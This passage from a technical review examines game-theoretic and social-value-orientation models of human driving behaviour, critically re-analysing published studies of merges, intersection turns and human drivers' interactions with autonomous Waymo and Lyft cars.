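3. List the actions in a fixed order, add up both sets of probabilities along the list, and find the largest gap between the two running totals. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
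4. Calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the driver's actions really followed the model's probabilities. Below 5 percent, reject the model for this situation. Otherwise, count a match.

A driver's score is the share of situations that match, and the table gives the average over all drivers. A score of 77 percent therefore means that, on average, 77 percent of a driver's situations matched the model, not that the model described 77 percent of drivers. The random model gives all seven actions the same probability.

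| Recording | Minimum visits to a situation | Levels, with categories | Levels, with exact values | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 101 (2,168 drivers) | 3 | 40.2% | 76.7% | 34.0% |
| US 101 | 5 | 34.8% | 72.7% | 20.5% |
| I-80 (1,835 drivers) | 3 | 46.4% | 71.5% | 14.9% |
| I-80 | 5 | 41.9% | 64.5% | 6.3% |

The I-80 results are more convincing because Albaba and Yildiz had not used that recording to set up the model. The network with exact values did far better than random choice on both roads.

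However, a match only means that the test failed to reject the model, and with three or five observations it often cannot reject even a bad one. Random choice passed in a third of the US 101 situations when only three visits were required. Albaba and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2019. When Albaba and Yildiz required five visits instead of three, random choice's pass rate fell more than the levels' did, which suggests that the levels capture something real about drivers' behaviour.

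The test result also depends on the order of the list, although actions such as "move left" and "brake hard" have no natural order. Suppose a driver meets a situation three times and keeps the same speed each time. If "keep speed" is first on the list, the largest gap between this driver and random choice is 6/7. Chance would produce a gap that large only 0.6 percent of the time, so the test rejects random choice. If "keep speed" is fourth, the largest gap is 3/7. Chance would produce a gap that large at least 19 percent of the time, so the test does not reject random choice.

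A bigger weakness is that random choice is easy to beat. Real drivers usually brake when the car ahead is too close, and almost any sensible car-following rule will predict this better than a model that is as likely to accelerate as to brake. Albaba and Yildiz chose the random model because other published models use different sets of actions, so they would have had to reprocess the recordings for each one. But their own level-0 rule uses the same actions, so they could have compared against it without reprocessing. Their averages do not separate the levels, so they don't show whether reasoning about other drivers adds anything to that rule.

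### Levels that change or fall between whole numbers

A driver with a fixed level cannot adapt when the other driver behaves differently than expected. In *Act to Reason*, Koprulu and Yildiz (2021) trained drivers at levels 1 to 3 for a highway merge, then trained another network to choose among those levels. Every half second, this network takes in the current traffic and selects a level, and the car then acts as a driver of that level would. The network has no record of the other cars' earlier behaviour, so it responds only to the present situation and does not estimate any driver's type.

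Koprulu and Yildiz ran 1,050 simulated merges for each combination of driver and traffic. In traffic that mixed levels 0 to 3, the driver who switched levels crashed in 1.5 percent of runs, compared with 37.1 percent for level 1, 3.9 percent for level 2 and 6.1 percent for level 3. The level-1 driver crashed in only 1.5 percent of runs among level-0 drivers, the kind it had trained with. In mixed traffic, it hit the car ahead in nine out of ten of its crashes.

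The switching driver may have done better because of its training rather than its ability to switch. Each fixed-level driver had trained in traffic of a single level, while the switching driver had trained in mixed traffic, which included every kind of driver it met in the test. A fairer comparison would have been a driver that trained in the same mixture but did not switch, much like Bouton and colleagues' drivers. The study also does not show whether people switch levels, because Koprulu and Yildiz used the I-80 recording to make the road layout, speeds and gaps realistic but did not compare their drivers' choices with those of the recorded drivers.

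Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, allowed levels that are not whole numbers. Suppose that in some situation a level-0 driver turns right 80 percent of the time and a level-1 driver 15 percent of the time. A real driver who turns right 40 percent of the time matches neither level. A straight line between the two levels would place this driver at level 0.62. Yaldiz and Yildiz instead fit a smooth curve through levels 0 to 3, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process.

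On the US 101 recording, the in-between levels matched 80.3 percent of situations. The earlier whole-number levels had matched 34.8 percent with the same categories of distance and speed, and 72.7 percent with exact values. Part of this improvement is automatic, because for each driver in each situation the program searched between 0 and 3 for the level that came closest to the recorded actions, then scored that level on the same actions. Yaldiz and Yildiz say that a better match is unsurprising with infinitely many levels to choose from. A fairer test would choose the level from some of a driver's actions and score its predictions of the rest.

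Most of the fitted levels were below 1.75, and the most common were between 1.1 and 1.5. Yaldiz and Yildiz point out that this resembles the guessing games, in which people rarely reason more than two steps ahead. But a level of 1.3 describes action probabilities between those of levels 1 and 2, not a number of steps, and a level-1 driver who makes more errors than the model allows for could have similar probabilities. The same person can also have a different level in every situation, so the fit does not show that drivers have a stable reasoning level.

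Yaldiz and Yildiz also prove that when an in-between driver is a weighted mixture of whole levels, the best response is one level above the level with the largest weight. Their proof assigns a reward of 1 to a driver who is exactly one level above the other, and 0 otherwise. Driving rewards can give a different answer. In the cognitive hierarchy example, T believed there was a 40 percent chance that M was level 0 and a 60 percent chance that M was level 1. By the theorem, T should respond to level 1 and hold. With the rewards in the merge table, T does better by yielding, because holding carries a 40 percent chance of a crash.

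### Nash play with errors at an intersection

In a 2021 study, Sarkar and Czarnecki compared level-based models with a much stronger alternative. They used a drone to film 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. For each second of footage, they set up a game from the viewpoint of each car turning left or right, which gave 12,526 games. Each game covers the next five seconds and includes the cars in lanes that cross the turning car's path and the cars directly in front of them.

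At the manoeuvre layer, a driver chooses between actions such as waiting for oncoming traffic and proceeding with the turn, each in a normal or an aggressive form. Sarkar and Czarnecki chose the reward weights themselves, giving half the weight to respecting pedestrians' right of way and a quarter each to making progress and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

Their 25 models belong to three families:

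- In the level-0 models, every driver follows either the maxmax or the maxmin rule, with errors.
- In the mixed models, some drivers follow one of these rules, and the others are level-1 drivers who best-respond to it, also with errors.
- In the noisy Nash models, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium in which everybody makes a definite choice, but sometimes choose another action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−λ · loss), where the loss is how much less the driver earns than at the equilibrium.

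The reward for a manoeuvre depends on the exact paths and speeds of the cars, so the models also differ in which trajectories a driver considers. In the simplest version, the driver considers one typical trajectory down the middle of the lane for each manoeuvre. Bounds sampling adds extreme trajectories along the edges of the lane and at the highest and lowest plausible speeds. A third version adds random variations around the typical trajectory. Models that use more than one trajectory apply maxmax or maxmin at the trajectory layer.

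Noisy Nash models with bounds sampling fitted the recording best. Sarkar and Czarnecki measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each extra parameter:

AIC = 2 · (number of parameters) − 2 · (log-likelihood of the data).

Lower values are better. The two best models scored −268 with maxmin at the trajectory layer and −264 with maxmax.

Sarkar and Czarnecki then fitted the models on three quarters of the data and predicted the actions in the remaining quarter, repeating this for 30 random splits. The noisy Nash models again did better than the level-based ones, except for the Nash model with a single trajectory per manoeuvre, which made the worst predictions of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore recommend a level-0 or mixed model for a planner that only has time to compute one trajectory for each of the other cars. That Nash model probably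 did badly because an equilibrium depends on every driver's rewards at once, so one unrealistic trajectory can change the predictions for everybody.

Some of the measures favour the Nash models. When a game has several equilibria, the formula uses the one that makes the driver's loss smallest. In the merge table, M has zero loss for going, measured against the equilibrium go/yield, and zero loss for waiting, measured against wait/hold. Both of T's actions also have zero loss. Even a crash counts as error-free, because each driver followed one of the two equilibria. Sarkar and Czarnecki estimate λ from these losses, so a high λ may partly reflect how many actions the model permits. Predicting new data is a stricter test, because a model that treats two actions as equally good has to divide its probability between them. The noisy Nash models also did well on that test, except for the one with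 a single trajectory.

In the mixed models, drivers were divided almost equally between level 0 and level 1. Sarkar and Czarnecki describe 0.519 as the share of level-1 drivers, but their equation uses the same symbol for the share of level-0 drivers. The level-1 share is therefore either 52 or 48 percent. None of the models includes level 2, so the result does not show how many drivers reason further than one step.

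The situation affected λ more than the choice of model did. In the noisy Nash model with the highest overall λ, λ averaged 28 for cars preparing to turn left and 386 for cars in the middle of a right turn. It averaged 263 when the light was about to turn green and 38 when the light would stay green for at least another ten seconds. A driver waiting at a red light has an obvious best action and does not need to reason about other drivers, so part of the model's success comes from moments when the traffic lights had already determined who would go first. Cars preparing to turn left, whose drivers often have to judge oncoming traffic, had the lowest λ of any position on the road in every model.

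No single model was best everywhere. When drivers chose an aggressive form of a manoeuvre, a level-0 model had a slightly higher average λ than the noisy Nash model (118 compared with 105). A later thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (Sarkar, 2022), extended the comparison to thirty models. It also develops ways to estimate, from drivers' recorded actions, how they balance safety against progress, instead of choosing the weights in advance.

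### Two simple drivers at level 0

Sarkar and Czarnecki then worked with Kate Larson on a more realistic level-0 driver. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2022), they argue that real drivers would not keep following a rule as crude as maxmax while an encounter develops. They replace it with two automata, simple rules that switch between waiting and proceeding as the situation changes.

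An accommodating driver prefers to wait and a non-accommodating driver prefers to proceed, but each does the opposite if the preferred action isn't safe enough. The driver's safety aspiration, a number between −1 and 1, sets the threshold for "safe enough". A driver with a low aspiration accepts smaller gaps.

A level-1 driver in this model learns about the other driver by elimination. Suppose M assumes that T is accommodating and that T's aspiration is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. T proceeds at a moment when the safest way to wait has a safety score of 0.3. If T's aspiration were 0.3 or lower, T would have waited, so only 0.5 and 1 remain. Two seconds later, T waits when the safest way to wait scores 0.6. That rules out 1, and M concludes that T's aspiration is 0.5. (The paper's formulas reverse these inequalities, but this example follows its description of how the automata work.) Like the method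 that narrows an interval of driving styles, elimination cannot restore a value it has wrongly ruled out.

The study also includes two Nash models in which drivers accept any action that is good enough. In the safety-satisfied model, a driver may choose any action that is at least as safe as the driver's aspiration or the equilibrium action, whichever is less safe. In the manoeuvre-satisfied model, a driver may choose any trajectory from the same manoeuvre as the equilibrium action, as long as it is better than every trajectory of the other manoeuvre.

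Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki tested the models on 1,678 games between a turning car and an oncoming car. The games came from the Waterloo recording and from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. The table gives each model's match rate, the share of games in which the recorded behaviour was among the actions the model allowed.

| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | inD, left turns | inD, right turns |
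|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, accommodating | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Level 0, non-accommodating | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Level 0, maxmax | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Level 1, responding to the automata | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Nash, safety-satisfied | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
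| Nash, manoeuvre-satisfied | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The safety-satisfied Nash model has the highest match rates among the models that reason about the other driver, although the level-1 model equals it on inD right turns. But the Nash model matched the recordings only when drivers had very low safety aspirations, averaging between −0.84 and −0.94. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki consider such low aspirations implausible and prefer the level-1 model, whose average aspirations were between −0.4 and 0.51. They assumed that real drivers have moderate aspirations and did not measure real drivers' aspirations.

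### What a match rate rewards

A model that allows more actions matches more games. A model that allows every action has a match rate of 1 but predicts nothing. The safety-satisfied Nash model comes close to this when aspirations are low, because almost any action is then safe enough. A game also counts as a match if any combination of the two drivers' aspirations makes the recorded behaviour possible. With five values for each driver, a model has 25 chances to match each game.

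The standard for a match was different for the quantal level-k models, which give every action a probability. A game counted as a match only if the recorded action had a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose drivers in some situation choose each of three trajectories equally often. A quantal model that gives each trajectory a probability of one third is exactly right, but its match rate is zero. The low match rates of quantal level-k are therefore weak evidence against it.

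A score based on probabilities avoids both problems. Suppose drivers in T's position yield in 82 percent of encounters. A model that allows only yielding has a match rate of 0.82, while one that allows both yielding and holding has a match rate of 1. The probability-based score is instead the average natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. A model that gives yielding a probability of 82 percent scores −0.47, and one that gives it 50 percent scores −0.69, so the more informative model has the better score. Sarkar and Czarnecki used a score of this kind when they predicted new data in the earlier study.

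The two automata together match every game, and their match rates add up to exactly 1 in every column, so each game matches only one of them. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki take the combined match as evidence that the automata describe level-0 drivers very well, but the automata only sort the drivers into those who tended to wait and those who tended to proceed. Because the researchers chose the automaton after seeing what the driver did, the fit describes the recorded behaviour rather than predicting it.

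The accommodating automaton is more informative on its own, because it has a higher match rate than every model of reasoning in all four columns even though an accommodating driver does not reason about other drivers. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki point out that most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic anyway. If 82 percent of drivers at Waterloo's left turns follow the same custom, reasoning levels can explain little more. The remaining 18 percent matter most to an autonomous car, and an overall match rate does not show whether the level-1 model could have predicted which drivers they were.

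Those drivers may also be the hardest to model. At Waterloo's left turns, some drivers became impatient and crept forward, and often no single safety aspiration in the models could explain all their actions. The problem was smaller in the German recordings, where the game began while the turning car was still behind the stop line.

### Planning without choosing a model

If no single model describes every driver, an autonomous car can use several. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki built a "robust" planner that considers both automata, the level-1 model and the two Nash models, each with five possible safety aspirations, for a total of 25 driver types. As in the level-1 model, the planner eliminates types inconsistent with what the other driver has done. It then evaluates each of its possible actions against each remaining type and chooses the one with the best worst-case result.

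Suppose M uses this planner in the merge table. At first, some of T's possible types would yield and others would hold. M could lose 10 by going, so M waits. If T's behaviour rules out every type that would hold, the worst result of going becomes 4, and M goes. A planner that prepared for every action T could physically take would never go, because T could always hold.

The planner's match rates were close to those of the level-1 model, between 0.52 and 0.67, but how closely a planner resembles human drivers is not a good measure of how well it drives. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki therefore simulated three situations based on common types of crash in the United States:

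- A car is waiting to turn left in the middle of an intersection when the light turns yellow, and two oncoming cars may or may not stop.
- A driver who wants to turn left is in the wrong lane just before an intersection, and needs another driver to make room.
- A parked car has to pull out into traffic while another car approaches from behind.

They varied the drivers' starting speeds and safety aspirations. On average, the robust and level-1 models reached the desired outcome more often than the Nash and quantal level-k models. In the parking and lane-change situations, they also succeeded fairly consistently across drivers with different aspirations. At the yellow light, success with any model depended mostly on the turning driver having a low safety aspiration, because cautious drivers got stuck in the intersection.

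Crashes occurred only in the lane change before the intersection, and there the robust planner had the highest crash rate:

| Model | Crash rate in the lane change |
|---|---|
| Robust | 5.3% |
| Level 1, responding to the automata | 5.2% |
| Quantal level-k | 2.6% |
| Nash, manoeuvre-satisfied | 2.2% |
| Nash, safety-satisfied | 0.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust planner, because drivers in the Nash models knew each other's safety aspirations. Quantal level-k drivers did not have this advantage, and they crashed half as often. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki explain that these drivers are more cautious because they always respond to a maxmax driver, who counts on getting the best possible outcome. The robust planner is also less cautious than its name suggests. It prepares for the worst type of driver, but if that type could act in several ways, it assumes the action that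 suits it best. For example, it assumes that a driver who might either make room or close the gap will make room.

### When drivers expect each other's errors

In Sarkar and Czarnecki's noisy Nash models, drivers make errors but do not expect errors from anybody else. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver's expectations include the other's errors. If p is the probability that M goes and q the probability that T yields, the equilibrium in the merge table has to satisfy two equations at once:

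p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(14q − 10)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(15p − 3)))

The expressions in the inner brackets are how much M gains by going instead of waiting, and how much T gains by yielding instead of holding. As λ grows, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. The 2025 model has separate λ values for the turning and oncoming drivers, and learns both instead of fixing them. The paper justifies this by arguing that a driver's rationality in a left turn depends mainly on their sense of collision risk and on the interaction itself.

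This is consistent with Sarkar and Czarnecki's finding that λ varies greatly with the situation. It also makes λ harder to interpret, because a learned λ can reflect factors missing from the rewards. Other games fitted to traffic have the same problem, including a differential game calibrated in 2026, which a later section discusses.

Expecting errors does not always determine who goes first. At a λ of 0.1, the two equations have one solution, in which M goes 46 percent of the time and T yields 60 percent. At a λ of 0.5, they have more than one. In one, M goes 88 percent of the time and T yields 99 percent; in another, M goes 3 percent and T yields 22 percent. An analyst who fits this model to fairly precise drivers still needs another way to decide which solution the drivers will follow.

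## Recorded traffic: do social weights fit?

Recordings don't directly show a driver's SVO or reasoning level. To test for SVO, researchers check whether a model that gives each driver a weight on the other driver's reward forecasts the recorded paths better than a model without one. The size of the improvement depends on which model they compare it against and when they choose the weight.

### Ninety-two merges

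Schwarting and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings, all of cars entering congested traffic from an on-ramp. In their baseline predictor, each driver plans their own best path and treats every other car as an obstacle that keeps to its lane. The other three predictors compute a Nash equilibrium between the drivers' trajectories and differ only in the SVO angle.

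| Predictor | SVO angle | Mean squared position error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | none | 1.0 |
| Egoistic game | 0° for everybody | 0.947 |
| Game with a fixed SVO | the constant that fits each merge best | 0.821 |
| Game with a moving SVO | re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's best-known result is that SVO reduces prediction error by 25 percent. That figure compares the moving SVO with the baseline, which has neither the game nor SVO. The egoistic game is a fairer comparison because only the angle differs, and against it the reduction is about 20 percent. Both percentages are for squared error. The root-mean-square error, in metres, falls by about 13 percent against the baseline and 11 percent against the egoistic game.

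For each merge, the researchers set the fixed SVO to the constant angle that fitted best, which could be known only after the merge was over. If 0° is among the candidate angles, the best one must fit at least as well as the egoistic game. It would usually fit better even if drivers had no social preferences. For example, if T slows because of brake lights further ahead, a high angle will match T's path better than 0° does.

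The test of the moving SVO was stricter, because the program estimated it from the drivers' behavior so far. It still beat the best constant by 8 percent, which suggests that something about the drivers changes during a merge. But a predictor that keeps re-estimating a parameter can also correct its own mistakes. A driver who has just started to drop back will probably continue for another second, while an egoistic model may keep wrongly predicting that the driver will close up. Re-estimating each driver's preferred speed or following distance might remove some of the same error. None of the four predictors does this, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the social part of the model. Schwarting and colleagues also learned the drivers' rewards from NGSIM, so the test doesn't show how well the model would transfer to other roads.

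### Why merging drivers look competitive

Schwarting and colleagues also compared the two groups' estimated angles and found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.2 percent of the time. The two groups are unlikely to be different kinds of people, because a driver on the ramp becomes a driver on the main road a few seconds later.

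Some of the difference may come from looking only at completed merges. In the merge table, M prefers to go first if M's angle is below 63.4°, and T prefers to let M in if T's angle is above 26.6°. If all drivers came from one population with angles spread evenly between 0° and 90°, the M drivers in encounters that end in go/yield would average 32° and the T drivers 58°, because these encounters include only M drivers who wanted to go first and T drivers who were willing to let them in.

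Urgency could have a similar effect, because M is running out of lane and T is not. If the learned rewards give M's urgency too little weight, the model can account for M's determination only by assigning M a lower angle.

### A weight that changes within seconds

In the paper's main example, one car tries to merge in front of another. At two seconds, both drivers' estimated angles are egoistic, and the driver on the main road leaves too little room for the merge. At five seconds, this driver drops back and their estimated angle becomes more prosocial. After the other car merges, the driver closes the gap and the estimate returns to egoistic.

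Psychologists treat SVO as a lasting disposition, which wouldn't change twice in one merge. The changing angle fits better with a temporary state of the interaction, such as whether the driver is making room at that moment. Even a driver with a constant angle of 0° could behave this way. In the merge table, an individualistic T holds while M waits, yields once M has committed to the gap, and has no reason to leave extra room afterwards.

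The estimate can still be useful for prediction, because whether T is dropping back out of kindness or caution matters little over the next second or two. The angle represents T's behavior compactly, and because it is part of a game, the model can also predict how T's path would change if M sped up or slowed down. But an autonomous car that has seen T make room once should not assume that T will do so at the next ramp, or that T will tolerate a more aggressive merge.

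A driver's angle might vary from moment to moment around a stable average. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same drivers through many encounters. The US 101 recording follows each car along only 640 metres of road, so it can show that the estimated angle changes but not whether each driver has a stable average.

### Left turns in Shanghai

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, studied left turns across oncoming traffic. They filmed an intersection in Shanghai for 100 minutes of the afternoon rush hour and extracted the paths of 210 cars turning left and 801 going straight. From these they formed 613 pairs, each with one turning car and one oncoming car.

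Their measure, the Interaction Preference Value (IPV), is also an angle, but it treats avoiding a collision as a group reward that both drivers share. In their model, a driver with angle θ maximises

cos θ · individual reward + sin θ · group reward,

after putting both rewards on a common scale. The individual reward covers progress and staying close to the normal path through the intersection. The group reward depends on how close the two cars come to each other and when. (The paper says that delaying the closest approach should raise the group reward, but its formula lowers it.) At a θ of 0°, a driver ignores the group reward altogether, whereas an individualist at an SVO of 0° still wants to avoid a crash. The two angles are therefore not interchangeable.

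The program estimates θ by comparing simulated paths with the recorded one, much like the distance-based method of Schwarting and colleagues. The table gives the average angles, converted from radians. It also shows how far ahead of the oncoming car the turning car would have arrived if both had kept their initial speeds.

| Outcome | Turning driver | Oncoming driver | Turning car's initial lead |
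|---|---|---|---|
| Turning driver yielded | 11° | 1° | −5.6 s |
| Turning driver went first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° | 2.8 s |
| Turning driver went first, competitively | −19° | −2° | 3.5 s |

The initial lead alone explains who went first in most cases. Turning drivers generally went when about three seconds ahead and yielded when well behind. The angle θ describes how they made the turn. Cooperative drivers took a straighter path, which moved the conflict point away from the oncoming car. Zhao and colleagues sorted these drivers into the two groups by the sign of θ, so the contrast between 15° and −19° results from the sorting.

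The competitive group had a longer initial lead, which suggests that drivers turned competitively when they had time to spare, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Competitive turns didn't leave significantly less time between the two cars than cooperative ones. When the researchers simulated a competitive driver (−22.5°), the cars collided if the driver started with a lead of 2.5 seconds but not with 3.5 seconds. At 3.5 seconds, the competitive driver made about as much progress as a cooperative one but left less time between the cars.

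Zhao and colleagues suggest that such drivers are showing that they won't yield. But the drivers may not be communicating anything. A driver with several seconds to spare can take the ordinary curve through the intersection without needing to create more distance, and the model may treat this as a lack of cooperation.

In this data too, the angle changed within single encounters. In one case, an oncoming driver who would have arrived first slowed down to let a turning car through. The turning driver accelerated and looked competitive, then eased off and looked cooperative once the gap was safe. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a driver's preference varies during an interaction, while the averages for each task, such as turning left or going straight, form a stable pattern. That pattern could reflect the rules of the road more than drivers' character, since turning drivers are supposed to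 give way to oncoming ones.

Estimating the angle θ reduced the average error in predicted position by 9.0 percent and the error at the end of the prediction by 14.5 percent, compared with the same model without the estimate. The predictions covered only 1.2 seconds, which is too short to test whether θ can predict a change of mind. When the researchers re-analysed one encounter with two other versions of the reward function, the values of θ changed but its rise and fall stayed much the same.

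### SVO inside a modern predictor

Later work has used SVO as an input to a neural network. *SocialTraj* (2025) takes three seconds of a car's motion and predicts the next five. It first estimates a probability distribution over the driver's SVO, using Bayes' rule and the maximum-entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning. It then samples SVO angles from this distribution and passes them to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible path. The diffusion model also receives the planned path of the autonomous car.

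On NGSIM, SocialTraj's average position error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 metres for the best of six earlier predictors. On highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, it was 0.24 metres compared with 0.31. These figures count only the closest of several generated paths, which can't be identified in advance on the road. SocialTraj's root-mean-square error on NGSIM after five seconds was 2.85 metres, compared with 3.33 metres for the best earlier predictor.

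The paper also reports that SocialTraj's error one second ahead is 67.7 percent lower than the same rival's, at 0.32 metres against 0.99. That rival was the least accurate of the six at one second. The most accurate had an error of 0.55 metres, and SocialTraj's error is 42 percent lower than that.

The researchers removed parts of the system or held them fixed to see what the SVO estimate contributed. Each cell gives the average error and the error after five seconds, in metres.

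| Extra inputs | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan nor SVO | 0.41 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.87 |
| Estimated SVO, no plan | 0.32 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.79 |
| Plan, SVO fixed at 0° | 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.81 |
| Plan, SVO fixed at 45° | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.76 |
| Plan, SVO fixed at 90° | 0.36 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.82 |
| Plan and estimated SVO | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.24 / 0.62 |

The only version without SVO also lacks the plan, so its much larger error doesn't measure the value of SVO alone. The closest substitute is a version that fixes the angle at 45° for every driver, which had an average error of 0.31 metres on NGSIM. Estimating each driver's angle therefore accounts for 0.03 metres of the 0.13-metre difference in error between the full system and the version with neither input.

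Even that small gain is hard to interpret. If the researchers retrained the network for each fixed angle, the three fixed versions should have performed about equally well, because a constant input carries no information. The spread from 0.31 to 0.36 metres would then be training noise, and it is larger than the gain from estimating the angle. If they did not retrain it, the fixed versions would be at a disadvantage, because the network had learned to rely on a varying angle.

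The estimated angles are sometimes implausible. In the I-80 merge mentioned earlier, the estimate for the driver on the main road went from about 0° to about 135° and then back to about 22.5° within several seconds. Pure altruism is 90°. At 135°, which the paper describes as strongly altruistic, the weight on the driver's own reward is −0.71, so the driver would prefer to be worse off. The car had been travelling at about 7 metres per second since before the merge began, and its driver may just have been in slow traffic.

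The paper assumes that SVO stays constant during short interactions, yet its estimates vary widely during this one, and the researchers attribute much of the system's accuracy to updating them. This design is sensible if the SVO angle summarizes recent driving, but it contradicts the assumption if the angle describes the driver's values.

### How drivers treat real autonomous cars

Public recordings from autonomous cars offer a different test of whether SVO is a fixed property of the driver. If it were, people would give an autonomous car's reward the same weight as another driver's, unless they cared less about a car with nobody at the wheel. Three studies have compared how drivers treat the two kinds of car, but none estimated an SVO.

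In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied human drivers who changed lanes directly in front of another car. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains short traffic recordings made by Waymo's autonomous cars in several American cities. They found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human drivers. At similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. The two groups overlapped heavily, so a randomly chosen gap in front of a Waymo car was shorter than one in front of a human driver only about 57 percent of the time. The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were less common in front of Waymo cars (9.1 percent) than in front of human drivers (14.4 percent).

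Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may feel safer in front of a car that brakes reliably. They take the drivers' higher relative speed as support for exploitation. But in 91 percent of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo car, the two cars were not getting closer together, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

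For Waymo cars, the median smallest distance during the lane change was 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. That moment is part of the lane change, so at least one of the two distances must mean something other than its definition suggests.

Even a reliable difference in gaps would not show that drivers care less about autonomous cars, because drivers could simply expect those cars to behave differently. In the merge table, whether M should go depends on how likely T is to yield. A driver who expects a Waymo car to brake more dependably therefore has a reason to cut in more often, even with the same angle.

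Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same dataset and found a difference in the opposite direction. They extracted 7,636 lane changes and used a clustering algorithm to sort the driving on each side into two groups, which they labelled cooperative and defective. A cooperative lane-changer moves across slowly and gently, and a cooperative driver in the target lane slows down. Their counts give the following shares of human drivers who cooperated:

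| Human driver's role | Other car is a Waymo | Other car has a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 61% of 1,706 | 57% of 5,397 |
| Behind, in the target lane | 32% of 533 | 25% of 5,397 |

Human drivers therefore looked slightly more considerate towards Waymo cars in both roles. But the labels describe only motion, so they can't show why a driver slowed down. Cooperative drivers in the target lane ended up about 5 metres per second slower on average, and some of them may have been braking for a traffic light or a queue. Chung and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of a method and warn against drawing firm conclusions from the dataset because its trajectories contain errors.

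Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver gained from cooperating or defecting, to check how often a lane change was a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, both drivers do better if both cooperate, but each has a reason not to. About 4 percent of lane changes were dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and 11 percent for the driver behind. These figures suggest that most lane changes are not social dilemmas, although Schwarting and colleagues had described driving as a sequence of them. But Chung and colleagues estimated the gains from drivers' behaviour, so the gains already include any concern for the other driver. An encounter that would be a dilemma for two selfish drivers may not look like one if the real drivers were considerate.

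Intersections where every approach has a stop sign make it easier to compare how drivers treat different autonomous cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,185 encounters in Waymo and Lyft recordings in which the cars' paths crossed, and more than 1,400 in which the cars merged into the same lane. For the crossing encounters, the table gives the average time between the first car leaving the conflict point and the second reaching it, and the hardest braking the second car would have needed to stop short of that point.

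| Order | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, human second | 4.08 s; 0.53 m/s² | 4.68 s; 0.61 m/s² |
| Autonomous first, human second | 3.83 s; 0.69 m/s² | 3.85 s; 0.88 m/s² |
| Human first, autonomous second | 5.33 s; 0.39 m/s² | 7.35 s; 0.65 m/s² |

Human drivers left less time behind an autonomous Lyft car than behind another human driver. The difference for Waymo cars could be chance. Drivers behind either kind of autonomous car also needed to brake harder. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that these drivers braked late because they were unsure whether the autonomous car would go or wait. If so, they misjudged the car rather than valued it less.

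When a human driver went first, Lyft cars needed to brake harder than Waymo cars, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that drivers bullied Waymo cars less often. But the 0.65 m/s² for Lyft cars is close to the 0.61 m/s² that human drivers imposed on each other in the same recordings, so it is weak evidence that drivers singled out Lyft cars. The lower figure for Waymo cars could come from Waymo's software rather than drivers' courtesy, because a car that slows down early needs less braking later.

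## What trajectories can and cannot reveal about a driver

A driver T who brakes for a merging car M may care about M's delay, or may just expect M to push in. The recorded path can look the same either way. M needs to know the reason, because a considerate T will probably still make room if M hesitates, while a T who was only avoiding a crash may close the gap. Reasoning levels and SVO angles are often not identifiable from recordings of ordinary traffic, meaning that the data cannot pin down their values.

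### One yield, two explanations

With the payoffs in the merge table, two different drivers in T's position both yield. One is prosocial (45°) and knows that T's choice will decide who goes first. The other is an egoist (0°) at reasoning level 1 who, under the "keep going" rule, expects M to go whatever happens.

We can tell them apart by changing how much M gains from going first. Suppose a large gap right behind T makes going first worth only 1 to M instead of 4.

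| M's gain from going | Prosocial T: yield / hold | Choice | Level-1 egoist: yield / hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.24 / 2.83 | yields | 2 / −10 | yields |
| 1 | 2.12 / 2.83 | holds | 2 / −10 | yields |

The prosocial driver now holds, because they weigh both rewards equally and yielding would lose them 2 while M gained only 1. The level-1 driver still yields, because their decision never depended on M's reward.

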